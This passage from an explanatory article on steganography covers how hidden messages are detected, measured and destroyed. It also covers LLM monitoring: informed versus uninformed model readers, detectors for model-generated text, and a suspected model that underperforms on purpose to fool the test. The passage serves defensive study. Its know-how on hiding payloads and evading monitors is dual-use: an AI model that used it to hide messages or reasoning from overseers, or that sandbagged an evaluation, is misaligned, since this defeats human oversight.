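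The inspector can apply the same function to the documents, but it gives random-looking bits for innocent documents too, so the inspector learns nothing from the result without the private key. Von Ahn and Hopper proved that, under standard assumptions about encryption, no inspector with realistic computing power can tell documents that carry a hidden message from innocent ones. An inspector with unlimited computing power could work out the private key from the public one, so the method cannot be perfectly secure.

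A published key need not look suspicious. In von Ahn and Hopper's example, a government employee wants to leak a story to a newspaper reporter. The reporter can print a public key every day because only the employee has anything to hide.

Two sides that have to avoid suspicion can create a shared key through messages that look innocent. Each picks a secret number, calculates a second number from it and hides that second number in ordinary messages. Each then combines their own secret with the number they received, and both get the same key. An inspector who extracts both hidden numbers still cannot feasibly calculate the key from them. The reader needs a one-bit signal that an exchange is taking place, or both sides can assume that it is and check at the end whether their keys match.

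A message may also have a reader its sender does not know about. Von Ahn and Hopper point out that a steganography program could pass its user's private key to the program's maker, and that nobody could discover this from the program's inputs and outputs. The inspector's list of likely readers should therefore include the supplier of the sender's software.

A key does not have to be something people agreed on. AI models can sometimes decode images without an agreed key, and shared starting weights can act like a key between two models. Cryptographic results also imply that a filter with less computing power than the intended reader cannot be relied on to block every message the reader could recover.

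### Comparing an informed reader with an uninformed one

When the reader is an AI model, the inspector may be able to run a copy and observe what it does with a text. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, use this to measure hidden information. They compare the suspected reader with a trusted model of similar ability that lacks the code. Both models do the same task, with and without the text.

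The usable information in a text, for a given reader, is the improvement it makes to that reader's best achievable score:

I = best score with the text − best score without it.

Unlike Shannon's measure, this depends on ability. A text in French has no usable information for somebody who knows only English, however much it contains in Shannon's sense. The steganographic gap is the difference between the two readers:

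gap = I(informed) − I(uninformed).

Dividing the gap by I(informed) gives a normalised gap. It is 0 if both readers benefit equally and 1 if only the informed reader benefits.

Anwar and colleagues trained language models to track a coin through a series of flips while writing code words instead of "heads" and "tails". The model with the largest code used "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. Its written reasoning raised its own accuracy by 52 percentage points. The same text raised the accuracy of a model whose code had only "Sun" and "Moon" by 37 points, so the normalised gap was 1 − 37/52, or 0.29. For a model with none of the code words, the gap was 0.92.

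The number of unknown words did not determine the gap. The gap between an informed reader that used only "Sun" and "Moon" and a model that knew neither word was 0.70, although two words were unknown in that case as well. When uninformed models had more time to think, they worked out the code more often and the gap shrank.

Anwar and colleagues also tested six ways of hiding an applicant's nationality in a summary of a loan application. In one, the word "employment" stood for English and "job" for Welsh. Nationality determined the correct decision, and a model that didn't know it could be right only about 70 percent of the time. The informed model was always right, while the uninformed model scored between 48 and 74 percent, depending on the code.

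This approach could reveal even a perfectly secure payload, because it tests the reader's behavior and doesn't require the text to look unusual. The result also depends on the payload's usefulness rather than its length. A comma used to signal an accomplice to act could produce a large gap with a single bit.

The measure is useless, though, if the inspector picks the wrong task. Anwar and colleagues scrambled the letters in some solutions to maths problems but left the digits alone. The gap was close to zero when the task was to find the answer, since the digits were still readable, but it rose sharply when the task was to spot remarks showing that the model knew it was being tested. An inspector who does not know what a payload might be about would have to try many tasks and could still miss it. Anwar and colleagues suggest choosing tasks that cover the known threats.

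The scores must also reflect the best each reader can do. In the loan experiment, one code used capital letters in headings for English applicants and lowercase letters for Welsh ones. The uninformed model scored 48 percent on these summaries, but 65 percent after it rewrote them in its own style. About a third of the original gap came from unfamiliar writing rather than the hidden nationality. A suspected reader might distort the result in the other direction by doing badly on purpose, or by not acting on the payload until after the test.

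Even an accurately measured gap between informed and uninformed readers does not show intent. The uninformed reader may simply be less capable, so Anwar and colleagues recommend comparing several. Text can also be harmful when the gap is zero. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to describe English loan applicants negatively and Welsh ones positively without mentioning nationality. A model without this training could predict the loan decisions just as accurately from the tone of the summaries, so by this measure the bias was not steganography.

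Because current models have only limited steganographic abilities, these experiments used codes that the researchers had planted or trained models to use. The method also requires the inspector to show the same text to both readers and observe their responses safely. An inspector can often do this with an AI model, but the warden cannot copy the prisoner in the other cell to test how he would respond.

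## Testing data for signs of a hidden message

An inspector who cannot observe the reader can still test the data for signs of a payload. This statistical testing, called steganalysis, can find differences too small for anyone to see. *Empirical Validation of the Square Root Law of Steganography* (Vlasov, 2019) describes a General Electric employee who in 2018 emailed himself a picture of a sunset with 40 Excel and MATLAB files hidden in it. The picture looked innocent, and the company's intrusion detection system did not flag it.

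### Counting neighbouring values

A sender can hide an encrypted payload in a grey photograph, whose pixels have values from 0 to 255, by overwriting the lowest bit of every pixel. Changing that bit only switches a pixel between two neighbouring values, such as 100 and 101. Because an encrypted payload has about as many 0s as 1s, the pixels in each pair of values end up split almost evenly between the two, however uneven the split was before.

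Provos and Honeyman (2003), in *Hide and Seek*, explain how Andreas Westfeld and Andreas Pfitzmann used a chi-square test to detect this:

1. Count the pixels that have each value.
2. Add up the two counts in each pair and halve the total to get the even split. Overwriting does not change the total, so the inspector does not need the original photograph.
3. For each value, square the difference between its count and the even split, then divide by the even split.
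4. Add up the results.

Here are invented counts for four pairs of values:

| Pair | Original counts | Counts with payload | Even split | Chi-square, original | Chi-square, with payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 101 | 620, 480 | 562, 538 | 550 | 17.8 | 0.5 |
| 102, 103 | 410, 350 | 371, 389 | 380 | 4.7 | 0.4 |
| 104, 105 | 300, 220 | 267, 253 | 260 | 12.3 | 0.4 |
| 106, 107 | 190, 130 | 151, 169 | 160 | 11.3 | 1.0 |
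| Total | | | | 46.1 | 2.3 |

If a payload has overwritten every lowest bit, chance alone produces a total of 2.3 or more about two times in three, so the second set of counts is what the inspector would expect from a payload. Chance would produce 46.1 or more only about twice in a billion times. A low total is therefore the suspicious one. (Westfeld and Pfitzmann used only one value from each pair, which makes the totals smaller but works in the same way.)

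The test also works on JPEG files, which store each block of 8 × 8 pixels as 64 numbers called coefficients. JSteg, the first publicly available program for hiding data in JPEG images, overwrites the lowest bits of these coefficients in order from the beginning of the image. An inspector can run the test on the first 1 percent of the image, then the first 2 percent, and so on. The signs of a payload are strong at first and disappear past the end of the message, so the inspector also learns the message's length.

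### Hiding that avoids the test

Later programs made the chi-square test less useful. OutGuess 0.1 uses a key to scatter the payload across the image, so it doesn't completely overwrite any part of the image. Provos and Honeyman responded by moving a fixed-size window across the image and testing each part separately. When the sender had changed 5 percent of the usable coefficients, this test detected more than 40 percent of payloads, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent.

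Provos then showed that a sender can hide the payload in some of an image's coefficients and adjust the others to restore the original count of each value. The chi-square test doesn't detect this payload because it uses only those counts.

Westfeld's program F5 avoids the even split in another way. It never swaps the two values in a pair, and instead moves a coefficient one step closer to zero. It also makes fewer changes. To hide three bits, F5 takes seven coefficients, numbers them from 1 to 7 and combines the numbers of those whose lowest bit is 1, using XOR on each binary digit. Suppose these are coefficients 1, 3, 4 and 7:

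001 XOR 011 XOR 100 XOR 111 = 001.

If the payload is 101, the sender compares it with 001. The two differ by 100, which is binary for 4, so the sender changes the lowest bit of coefficient 4. The remaining numbers, 1, 3 and 7, now give 101. One change is always enough, and one time in eight none is needed. Each change therefore carries 3.43 bits on average, compared with 2 bits for plain overwriting.

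Jessica Fridrich and her colleagues found ways to detect OutGuess and F5. They cut four pixels off the image so that the 8 × 8 blocks fell in different places, then compressed it again. The result has roughly the same statistics as the original image before anything was hidden in it, so an inspector can compare the suspect image with it. For OutGuess, they measured the jumps in brightness at the edges of blocks, which increase with the payload. In a test on 70 images, 24 of them with payloads, their estimates of the message length had an average error of −0.48 percent, with a spread of about 6 percent.

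They had tested their method for detecting F5 on only 20 images. When Provos and Honeyman tested it on 1,000, the false alarm rate was fairly high.

### Detectors that learn from examples

Each of these tests works against a particular program. Siwei Lyu and Hany Farid instead trained a classifier on 1,800 images without payloads and 1,800 with them. It used 72 statistics from each image, such as how well one could predict fine detail from neighbouring detail. The payloads were themselves small images. With a false alarm rate of 1 percent, the classifier found the following shares of them:

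| Size of hidden image (pixels) | Found in JSteg images | Found in OutGuess images |
|---|---|---|
| 256 × 256 | 99.0% | 95.6% |
| 128 × 128 | 99.3% | 82.2% |
| 64 × 64 | 99.1% | 54.7% |
| 32 × 32 | 86.0% | 21.4% |

A classifier of this kind can detect messages hidden by several programs, but Provos and Honeyman warn that one trained on a single collection of images may do worse on other kinds of picture. For example, a classifier trained on landscapes may do worse on indoor photographs.

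Senders, meanwhile, began to choose where in the image to make changes. Barni, Campisi and colleagues (2023), in *Information Forensics and Security*, explain that changes are easier to detect in blue sky, water or blurred areas than in sand, grass or trees, where the original is already irregular. Modern programs give every possible change a cost, which is high in smooth areas and low in textured ones, and keep the expected total cost as small as possible. If changing a coefficient costs c, the best probability of changing it is

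p = 1 / (1 + e^(λc)),

where the sender sets λ to fit the length of the payload. With λ = 1, the sender changes a coefficient of cost 1 about 27 percent of the time, and it can carry 0.84 bits. A coefficient of cost 5 changes only 0.7 percent of the time and carries 0.06 bits. Most of the payload therefore ends up in the textured areas.

Inspectors responded by using many more statistics. According to Vlasov, a leading detector for JPEG images in 2008 used 274, while the one Vlasov used in 2019 had 22,510. Neural networks have since replaced most of these hand-built statistics. They learn directly from images with and without payloads, and Barni and colleagues report that they detect almost every hiding method much more accurately. Networks built to recognise objects need some adjustment for this task, because they average neighbouring pixels at an early stage, which removes the faint irregularities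 that a payload leaves.

Even so, modest payloads are hard to detect. Vlasov tested J-UNIWARD, a program that hides data in textured areas, on two collections of photographs. The error in this table is the average of the false alarm rate and the miss rate, so guessing would score 50 percent:

| Image size (pixels) | Payload (bits) | Pixels per payload bit | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1056 × 792 | 36,223 | 23 | 22.5% |
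| 1792 × 1344 | 41,287 | 58 | 20.3% |

The smaller payload could hold 141 encryption keys of 256 bits each, and the detector was still wrong more than one time in five.

Neural-network detectors reduce how much a sender can hide without being detected. In *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography*, Dworetzky and Fridrich (2025) measured how much a sender could hide across a group of images at a detection error of 20 percent. The sender could hide about three times as much when both sides used a detector with hand-built statistics as when both used SRNet, a neural network.

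### The square root law

A sender can safely hide more in a larger cover, but the safe amount grows much more slowly than the cover. The word pairs from the letter show why. Innocent writers choose the rarer word one time in ten, while a sender hiding an encrypted bit in a pair chooses it half the time, so each hidden bit adds 0.4 rarer words on average.

An innocent text with n pairs has about n/10 of the rarer words. The standard deviation, which measures how much this number typically varies by chance, is

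√(n × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3√n.

If the sender hides m bits at random places in the text, the number of rarer words rises by about 0.4m. Compared with the chance variation, the rise is

0.4m / 0.3√n = 1.33 m/√n.

The square of this ratio measures how easy the payload is to detect. It is about 1.78 r²n, where n is the size of the cover and r = m/n is the payload rate. To keep detectability constant, the sender has to keep m proportional to √n.

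This table shows the payload that raises the number of rarer words by two standard deviations:

| Word pairs in text | Standard deviation | Payload (bits) | Share of pairs used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 15 | 15% |
| 10,000 | 30 | 150 | 1.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 300 | 1,500 | 0.15% |

An inspector who sets the threshold halfway between the averages for innocent text and the sender's text will be wrong about 16 percent of the time in each case. A text 100 times as long can safely hold only 10 times as much. If the sender used 1.5 percent of the pairs in the longest text, the number of rarer words would rise by 20 standard deviations, and the inspector would almost certainly notice.

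Ker (2010), in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, proves the square root law for covers made of n independent random bits. As the cover grows, an inspector can detect a payload that grows faster than √n as accurately as they like, but if the payload grows more slowly than √n, every test eventually becomes almost useless. Filler, Ker and Fridrich (2009), in *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers*, extend the proof to covers in which each element depends on the one before, which is closer to how neighbouring pixels behave.

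Ker reports that the law also requires the sender's key to grow at least in proportion to the payload. A shorter key allows so few possible sets of hiding places that an inspector with enough computing power could in principle check them all.

Under the square root law, when someone keeps sending messages past an inspector who tests them together, each new message adds less to the total that can be safely hidden. If one letter can safely carry 20 bits, a hundred letters can carry only 200 bits in total, and the hundredth adds about one bit.

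### Experiments on the law

Ker, Pevný and colleagues (2008) tested the law on digital images in *The square root law of steganographic capacity*. They used three real hiding methods, four detectors and a range of payload and image sizes, and the results closely followed the law.

Vlasov repeated the JPEG experiments with J-UNIWARD and a newer detector, on 9,539 photographs from one camera and 10,000 from several others. The work took ten months of computing time. Each image was available in several sizes, and Vlasov made the payload grow with size in different ways:

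- When the payload stayed the same, larger images made it harder to detect.
- When the payload grew in proportion to the number of pixels, larger images made it easier to detect.
- When the payload grew with the square root of the number of pixels, detection stayed about equally accurate.

A payload proportional to √n × log n gave an even steadier result. Codes like the one in F5 help explain this. A larger image has more places for each payload bit, so the sender can choose a code that carries more bits per change. The number of safe changes still grows with √n, but each change carries slightly more of the payload as the image grows.

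Dworetzky and Fridrich studied a sender who spreads a payload over many photographs and uses a detector of their own to choose where to put it. They assumed that the safe payload grows as nᵞ, where n is the number of images, and estimated γ for groups of 16 to 4,096 images. The square root law corresponds to γ = 0.5. In these examples, the inspector's error stayed at 20 percent:

| Sender's detector | Inspector's detector | Way of spreading the payload | γ | Increase in safe payload with 100 times as many images |
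|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu2, a neural network | Xu2 | Balanced | 0.85 | 50 times |
| SRNet | SRNet | Balanced | 0.79 | 38 times |
| Hand-built statistics | SRNet | Balanced | 0.50 | 10 times |
| Hand-built statistics | Xu2 | Greedy | 0.13 | 1.8 times |

The balanced sender hides enough data to raise every image's score on the sender's own detector by the same amount, unless an image reaches capacity first. The greedy sender fills the images whose scores rise least and leaves the others unchanged.

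The values above 0.5 come from photographs that barely affect the detector's score even when full. A larger collection contains more of these, and the sender can put much of the payload in them. The usual proofs of the square root law exclude such photographs. But if the inspector uses a different detector from the sender's, the payload is easy to detect in some of the photographs the sender considered safe. In Dworetzky and Fridrich's model, this mismatch slows the growth of the greedy sender's safe payload even if the inspector has the worse detector. The inspector therefore has good reason to keep the choice of detector secret.

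### Which senders the law limits

The square root law applies only to imperfect methods, which change the probabilities of the data. A perfectly secure method leaves them unchanged, so its safe payload can grow in proportion to the size of the cover.

Researchers disagree about which case is realistic. Filler, Ker and Fridrich argue that neither side knows the exact probabilities of complex covers such as photographs, and that nobody is likely to ever build a perfectly secure method for them. Ker asks how anyone could know that a real method was perfect. In *The square root law of steganography* (2017), he presents the law as a robust rule of thumb for imperfect methods.

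Che, Bakshi and Jaggi (2013), in *Reliable Deniable Communication*, recommend taking such results "with a pinch of salt" because the results depend on restrictive assumptions about the sender. They note that other researchers have designed methods whose payload grows in proportion to the size of the cover, and they attribute the difference to disagreement about which methods are realistic.

Their own work shows that the safe payload depends on what the inspector knows about the noise. They consider a sender who either transmits over a noisy channel or stays silent, and an inspector who receives a noisier signal than the reader does. If everyone knows the exact noise levels, the safe payload grows in proportion to √n. If the noise levels could lie anywhere within a known range, it can grow in proportion to n, because the inspector may mistake the message for ordinary noise.

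The same thing can happen with the word pairs. Suppose some innocent writers use the rarer word 12 percent of the time instead of 10. A sender who normally uses it 10 percent of the time can hide about 500 bits in 10,000 pairs, or about 50,000 bits in a million, and still match those writers' average. Matching them protects the sender much less if the inspector has the sender's earlier letters for comparison.

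For photographs, the evidence supports treating senders as imperfect, although Dworetzky and Fridrich's results show that the safe payload may grow faster than the square root. For text from a language model, however, a sender who runs the model can calculate the exact probability of every word, so an inspector should not rely on the square root law to limit the payload.

### Why most flagged files may be innocent

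Suppose one file in 10,000 has a payload. A test catches 95 percent of payloads and wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent files. If an inspector runs it on a million files, the expected results are:

| | Files | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a payload | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Innocent | 999,900 | 9,999 | 989,901 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,094 | 989,906 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 flagged files have a payload, or 0.94 percent. In general, if P is the share of files with payloads, D the share of payloads the test catches and F the false alarm rate, the share of flagged files that really have payloads is

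PD / [PD + (1 − P)F].

Catching every payload would raise this share only to 0.99 percent, while reducing the false alarm rate from 1 percent to 0.01 percent would raise it to about 49 percent. A second test also helps if it does not make false alarms on the same files as the first.

Provos and Honeyman faced this problem when they looked for hidden messages on the internet. They downloaded more than two million images linked to eBay auctions, partly because of news reports that people were hiding messages there. Their program Stegdetect flagged about 17,000 of the images. It flagged a similar share of a million images from Usenet discussion groups, and they thought most of those were probably false alarms.

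A flagged image still needs checking, which can take far longer than the test. Provos and Honeyman checked images by trying passwords from a dictionary. For JPHide, the program that Stegdetect reported most often, one computer took ten days to try 577,000 words on 300 images. At that speed, trying their full dictionary of 850,000 words on 17,000 images would have taken more than two years, so they divided the work among about 60 computers. Because checking was so slow, they preferred a test that missed many payloads to one with many false alarms.

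### Tests on text from language models

Text detectors have developed much as image detectors have. Yan and colleagues reviewed 60 methods based on neural networks. Some look for words that are unlikely given the preceding words, and others look for odd short phrases or for links between a text and its author's other posts. More recent methods use language models. One gives ChatGPT up to 32 labelled examples and asks it whether a new sentence has a payload. Another combines a language model with a database of common knowledge to find logical inconsistencies in social media posts. The review lists only five detection methods suited to large language models and describes the approach as underexplored.

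The tests of these detectors reveal little about how well they work on modern chatbot output. Of the 60 methods, 46 used a collection of Twitter posts from 2009, 43 used film reviews from a 2011 collection, and 31 used news articles collected by 2017. Researchers usually use sentences from such a collection as the examples without a hidden message. They then give the opening words of those sentences to a language model, which continues them with a payload hidden in its word choices.

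In this comparison, people wrote the innocent examples and a model wrote the ones with payloads, so a detector can score well just by recognising a model's style. It might then flag all of a chatbot's output, with or without a payload. A fair test for chatbot output would compare text from the same model with and without payloads, using the same prompts and settings.

An inspector who knows the model, the prompt and the settings can calculate how likely each word was. Without that information, the calculation can be badly wrong. Suppose the word "mint" has a probability of 0.3 after a prompt about roast boar but only 0.001 without the prompt. Its surprisal is then 1.7 bits for an inspector who knows the prompt and about 10 bits for one who doesn't. Innocent texts with unfamiliar prompts will therefore look suspicious, and the inspector has to raise the threshold to avoid flagging them all,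 which lets more payloads through.

Assuming the wrong model or settings causes similar errors. Text from a model that often picks unlikely words will look odd to an inspector who assumes more cautious settings. Differences between innocent texts can easily be larger than the trace a payload leaves. Training a detector on text from many models and prompts makes it less likely to mistake such differences for a payload, but the detector may also learn to ignore small changes that would have exposed a sender.

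If the sender's method is perfectly secure, knowing all these details does not help either, unless the inspector can use evidence from outside the text, such as the model's internal activity.

Practical mistakes may be easier to find than small changes in probability. Yan and colleagues note that many programs stop writing as soon as they have hidden the whole payload, so the text can break off unnaturally. They also note that most studies of hiding methods do not ask people to judge the texts.

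### What a negative result supports

In the example of a million files, passing the test lowers the chance that a file has a payload from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 198,000. This assumes that the test catches 95 percent of payloads, and no test does so for every hiding method and payload size. If the sender uses a method that the test cannot detect, the chance is almost the same after the file passes as it was before.

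An inspector should therefore certify only that a file has no payload from the methods tested, above a given size, and state how often the test misses such payloads. Stegdetect's results show how specific this has to be:

| Hiding program | Payloads that Stegdetect missed |
|---|---|
| JSteg, under 50 bytes | Almost all |
| JSteg, over 150 bytes | Under 10% |
| JPHide | At least 20% |
| OutGuess | About 60% |

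If an image passes, the inspector could report that Stegdetect found no sign of a JSteg payload over 150 bytes, and that it misses fewer than one in ten such payloads. The same result would be weak evidence that nobody used OutGuess, and no evidence that nobody used a program Stegdetect cannot recognise. The image could still contain a stolen 256-bit encryption key hidden with JSteg, because the key takes up only 32 bytes.

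## Altering the data and removing the sender's choices

An inspector who alters the data can destroy a payload without finding it. Postal censors did this during the Second World War. *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) describes how censors deleted lovers' X's from letters, moved the hands of watches in shipments and reworded telegrams. One censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and the recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?" Hopper and colleagues report that other censors deleted innocent-looking sentences or whole paragraphs at random.

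An inspector can treat the letter with 20 word choices in the same way, by tossing a coin for each pair of words and writing whichever word comes up. The letter still describes the same weather, but the reader gets 20 random bits that don't depend on the sender's choices.

Altering only some of the words is much less effective. Suppose the sender has 10,000 word pairs and the inspector redraws a share of them at random. Half of the redrawn words come out the same as before, so the error rate is half that share:

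| Share of words redrawn | Bits that arrive wrong | Most the sender can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 5,310 bits |
| 50% | 25% | 1,887 bits |
| 90% | 45% | 72 bits |
| 100% | 50% | 0 |

The inspector could also follow a fixed rule, such as always writing the more common word. This removes the same 20 bits from the letter, and anyone can check afterwards that the inspector followed the rule.

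A stricter inspector would discard the letter and write a new one. The new letter lists the ten towns alphabetically, drops the decimals from the temperatures and goes out at noon every day. This removes all the choices that added up to 127 bits. It also removes any others in the old file that the inspector failed to notice, because the inspector copies only ten whole numbers.

Those ten numbers can still carry a payload. If the sender reports each temperature as one degree too low, correct or one degree too high, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible reports, so one report can carry 15.8 bits. To stop this, the inspector needs a thermometer in each town.

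### What different alterations remove

Each kind of alteration overwrites some choices and leaves others:

| Alteration | Choices it overwrites | Choices it leaves | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing text | Words, spelling, spacing, order of clauses | Facts, opinions, choice of topics | Lost nuance and occasional errors |
| Re-encoding an image | Lowest bits, details stored with the file | Subject, composition, brightness of large areas | Some loss of quality |
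| Normalising network traffic | Unused fields and padding in packets | Contents, timing and number of packets | Some network tools stop working |
| Converting a file to a simpler format | Comments, editing history, hidden layers | Visible text and pictures | Lost formulas, links and ability to edit |

Anderson and Petitcolas note that almost any simple filter changes many of the lowest bits in an image. An inspector could replace all 36 million lowest bits in a 12-megapixel photograph with random bits, and nobody would see the difference. But a sender who expects this can make larger changes, or repeat the payload in many places. For example, the sender could pass 1,000 bits by making each of 1,000 patches slightly lighter or darker, and those changes may well survive filtering and compression.

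The inspector can also make the payload hard to locate. Cropping a picture shifts every pixel from its expected position. Anderson and Petitcolas randomly deleted a few of the samples that make up a sound recording and duplicated about as many others. Nobody in their laboratory heard the change when they did this to one sample in 500 of classical music or, with more careful processing, one in 50 of recorded speech. The resulting shifts of a few tens of microseconds were enough to confuse a typical hiding program.

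Compression is a useful defence because it discards detail that people cannot perceive, where a sender would like to hide a payload. No compression program removes all of this detail. One method that Anderson and Petitcolas describe adds a faint echo to a recording, delayed by half a millisecond to encode a 0 and by a full millisecond to encode a 1. Listeners usually cannot hear the echo, but software can measure its delay.

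Network devices that normalise traffic rewrite the parts of each packet that don't affect its contents. Filling the padding with zeros does no harm to honest users, but other fields have a purpose. The 8-bit time-to-live field, for instance, limits how many machines may forward a packet. Setting it to 64 in every outgoing packet removes up to eight hidden bits from each, but also breaks tools that trace a packet's route by varying it. Computers also choose a 32-bit initial sequence number, where they start counting the data they send in each TCP connection. A device that replaces this number has to remember the change and correct the count in every later packet.

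Paraphrasing is harder to assess, because the sender can hide a payload in features that often survive it. Research on watermarks, hidden marks that show where a text came from, gives a rough idea of how much data can survive. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) reports that even the highest-capacity watermarks built to survive editing carry only about 1 bit for every 128 bits of entropy. At that rate, a page with 1,500 bits of entropy would carry about 12 bits, and a 256-bit key would take 22 pages. A sender who needs less protection against editing could hide more.

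Whoever paraphrases a text gets to choose its words. If the inspector uses a language model to paraphrase, the original writer's payload may be lost, but the model, or someone who has tampered with it, may add another. Some texts, such as contracts and computer code, cannot be reworded much.

### The NRL pump

A device that controls when messages are forwarded can disrupt a timing channel. Kang and Moskowitz designed one at the US Naval Research Laboratory and described it in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (1993).

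Suppose an unclassified computer sends reports to a classified one. The reports contain no secrets, but the unclassified computer needs an acknowledgement of each report before it can safely delete its copy. A malicious program on the classified computer could pass secrets back by choosing when to acknowledge. If it waits either one or two units of time, it can pass up to 0.694 bits per unit of time, the same as the program with two delays. With more delays to choose from, the maximum approaches 1 bit per unit.

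If the shortest possible response takes a millisecond, the channel can carry up to 1,000 bits per second. An engineer could get below the Orange Book's threshold of 1 bit per second by making every acknowledgement take more than a second, but the unclassified computer could then send less than one report per second. Removing acknowledgements would close the channel, but reports could then get lost without the sender knowing.

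The pump sits between the two computers and works as follows:

1. It stores each report from the unclassified computer in a queue and sends the acknowledgement itself.
2. It passes the reports to the classified computer, which acknowledges them to the pump.
3. It adds random delays to the acknowledgements it sends to the unclassified computer.

The queue usually separates the two streams of acknowledgements, but a malicious program on the classified computer can refuse reports until the queue is full. The pump then has no room for a new report until the program accepts an old one, so the program again controls the timing. The random delays make this signal much harder to read.

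Kang and Moskowitz's design barely hinders honest users. Without malicious programs, it leaves the average delay unchanged in both directions. It also keeps communication reliable, because a computer that receives no acknowledgement sends the report again.

The pump reduces the leak but doesn't close it. If the classified computer stays slow for long, the unclassified one has to slow down too, and a malicious program can use this to send a signal. Suppose the random delays have a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds and the program shifts their average by 1 millisecond. The receiver then has to average about 400 acknowledgements before the shift is two standard errors. Each bit therefore takes hundreds of acknowledgements, whereas before the pump almost every acknowledgement carried one.

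### How much alteration a payload can survive

Hopper and colleagues proved that a payload can survive any inspector whose alterations stay within known limits. They needed a limit because an inspector with complete freedom could replace every message with a fresh innocent one, which would destroy both the hidden payload and whatever the honest users wanted to say.

In the simplest version of the method, the sender and reader secretly agree on two unrelated, innocent letters, such as one about the weather and one about a cousin's wedding. The first stands for 0 and the second for 1. The inspector may reword the letter, but the reader can tell which one was sent as long as it remains recognisable.

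For a longer payload, the sender and reader use their key to generate a new pair of letters for each bit. If the reader has a 10 percent chance of mistaking an altered letter for the other one in the pair, sending five letters for each bit reduces the chance of an error to 1 in 100,000. Hopper and colleagues considered this method impractical and presented it only as a proof that robust hiding is possible. The method requires both sides to produce exactly the same innocent letters from the same random numbers, which was difficult in 2002, but a language model can do it.

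Another method, designed for text, divides each document into short overlapping strings of characters and uses a secret key to choose which string carries a bit. An inspector who alters 10 percent of the strings without knowing the key has at most a 10 percent chance of altering the one that carries the bit. The sender can add redundancy so that the receiver can correct the resulting errors, as with any noisy channel.

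A hidden channel is much easier to disrupt when the sender and reader don't share a key. *A square-root law for active wardens* shows that the number of errors an inspector needs to disrupt such a channel grows no faster than the square root of the cover's length. Spreading a message over a larger cover therefore makes it easier to disrupt.

Suppose a sender hides one bit in a million random bits by making either 1s or 0s the majority. In innocent data, the number of 1s typically differs from 500,000 by about 500, so flipping 500 or so of the majority bits, only 0.05 percent of the data, is often enough to change the majority. With 100 million bits, the typical difference is 5,000, so flipping about 0.005 percent of the data is often enough. The sender could create a larger majority, but then the data would no longer look innocent.

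The law holds even if the inspector can only add random errors, and even if the hidden message is very short. It does not apply once the sender and reader share a key. An inspector who wants to stop two strangers from communicating should therefore start altering their data before they can exchange a key. If they already share one by then, light alterations may achieve little.

No rewording will remove a payload that lies in the meaning. If the telegram's recipient was waiting for the word "dead", the censor disrupted the signal. If the news of the death was itself the signal, "father is deceased" delivered it just as well. To block it, the censor would have had to withhold or falsify the news, which is a serious matter if a father really has died. (Meaning is not the only thing that can survive: a model's traits can sometimes pass to another model through paraphrased training data.)

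### The missiles and the silos

An inspector can avoid much of this trouble by leaving the sender no choices. Simmons learned how hard that is while working on a plan to count nuclear missiles.

*The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) starts its account in 1978, when the United States was considering a way to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. According to the textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control*, the Americans planned to have giant trucks move 100 missiles at random among the silos, and the trucks would look the same whether or not they carried a missile. A Soviet first strike would then have to destroy all 1,000 silos.

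The Soviets needed to be sure there were no more than 100 missiles. Under the plan, a Soviet sensor in each silo would report a single bit, "missile" or "no missile", through an American monitoring station to Moscow. Each report would carry a digital signature, extra data that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that others can check. This would stop the Americans from faking an empty silo. The Americans had to make sure that nothing except the one bit got out. In terms of the prisoners' problem, the sensor was the sender, Moscow was the reader and the United States was the inspector.

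Ten extra bits would have been enough to identify one of 1,000 silos, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If every sensor that detected a missile could add its silo's number to its report, Moscow would have needed to hit only 100 silos instead of all 1,000. Simmons recalls that the earliest hidden channels could carry only a couple of bits, but at two bits per report, five reports from the same silo would reveal its number.

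Simmons's 1984 paper shows how authentication makes room for such bits. In its example, a message has 48 bits of information followed by 16 zeros. The sender encrypts all 64 bits with a secret key. The inspector has a different key that can only decrypt, and uses it to check that the result is the expected message followed by 16 zeros. Only 2⁴⁸ of the 2⁶⁴ possible encrypted messages pass this check.

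Now suppose the sender has two secret encryption keys, and the inspector's key decrypts messages from either. Every message then has two valid encrypted versions. Whichever one arrives, the inspector can decrypt it and will find exactly the agreed text. The reader encrypts that text with each secret key, sees which version matches the one sent, and so learns one hidden bit. Twice as many encrypted messages now pass the check, so the hidden bit reduces the authentication from 16 bits to 15.

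The inspector correctly found that the decrypted message contained nothing extra. The sender had hidden a bit by choosing between two encrypted versions of that message, and the inspector had assumed there was only one.

Anderson and Petitcolas describe the prisoners' problem as a ruse that Simmons used to interest academics in the underlying problem while the work on treaties was classified. Sandia Lab News' *Gus Simmons* (2024) credits him with developing authentication protocols critical to maintaining nuclear arms treaties.

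Some details of the missile story are doubtful. Simmons published his account about 20 years later, with drawings based on old notes that he no longer fully understood. It links the plan to SALT II, a 1979 arms treaty, but that treaty did not limit the United States to 100 Minuteman missiles. Simmons may have confused the Minuteman with the MX, a newer missile that the Air Force did plan to move among many shelters. Exactly how the original flaw worked and how serious it was are also unclear. The US National Security Agency reportedly accepted that the channel was possible in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent in practice.

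These doubts don't affect the mathematics, which anyone can check in the 1984 paper. The United States never used the plan, and Simmons attributed this to its cost. *Nuclear Command and Control* reports that a later missile treaty relied on sampling. The Soviets could name 20 silos, and the Americans would open them for inspection by satellite. Sampling involved no signature in which to hide anything, but it gave a less exact count. With 100 missiles in 1,000 silos, an inspection of 20 would find two on average, and with 200 missiles it would find four.

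### The free number in a digital signature

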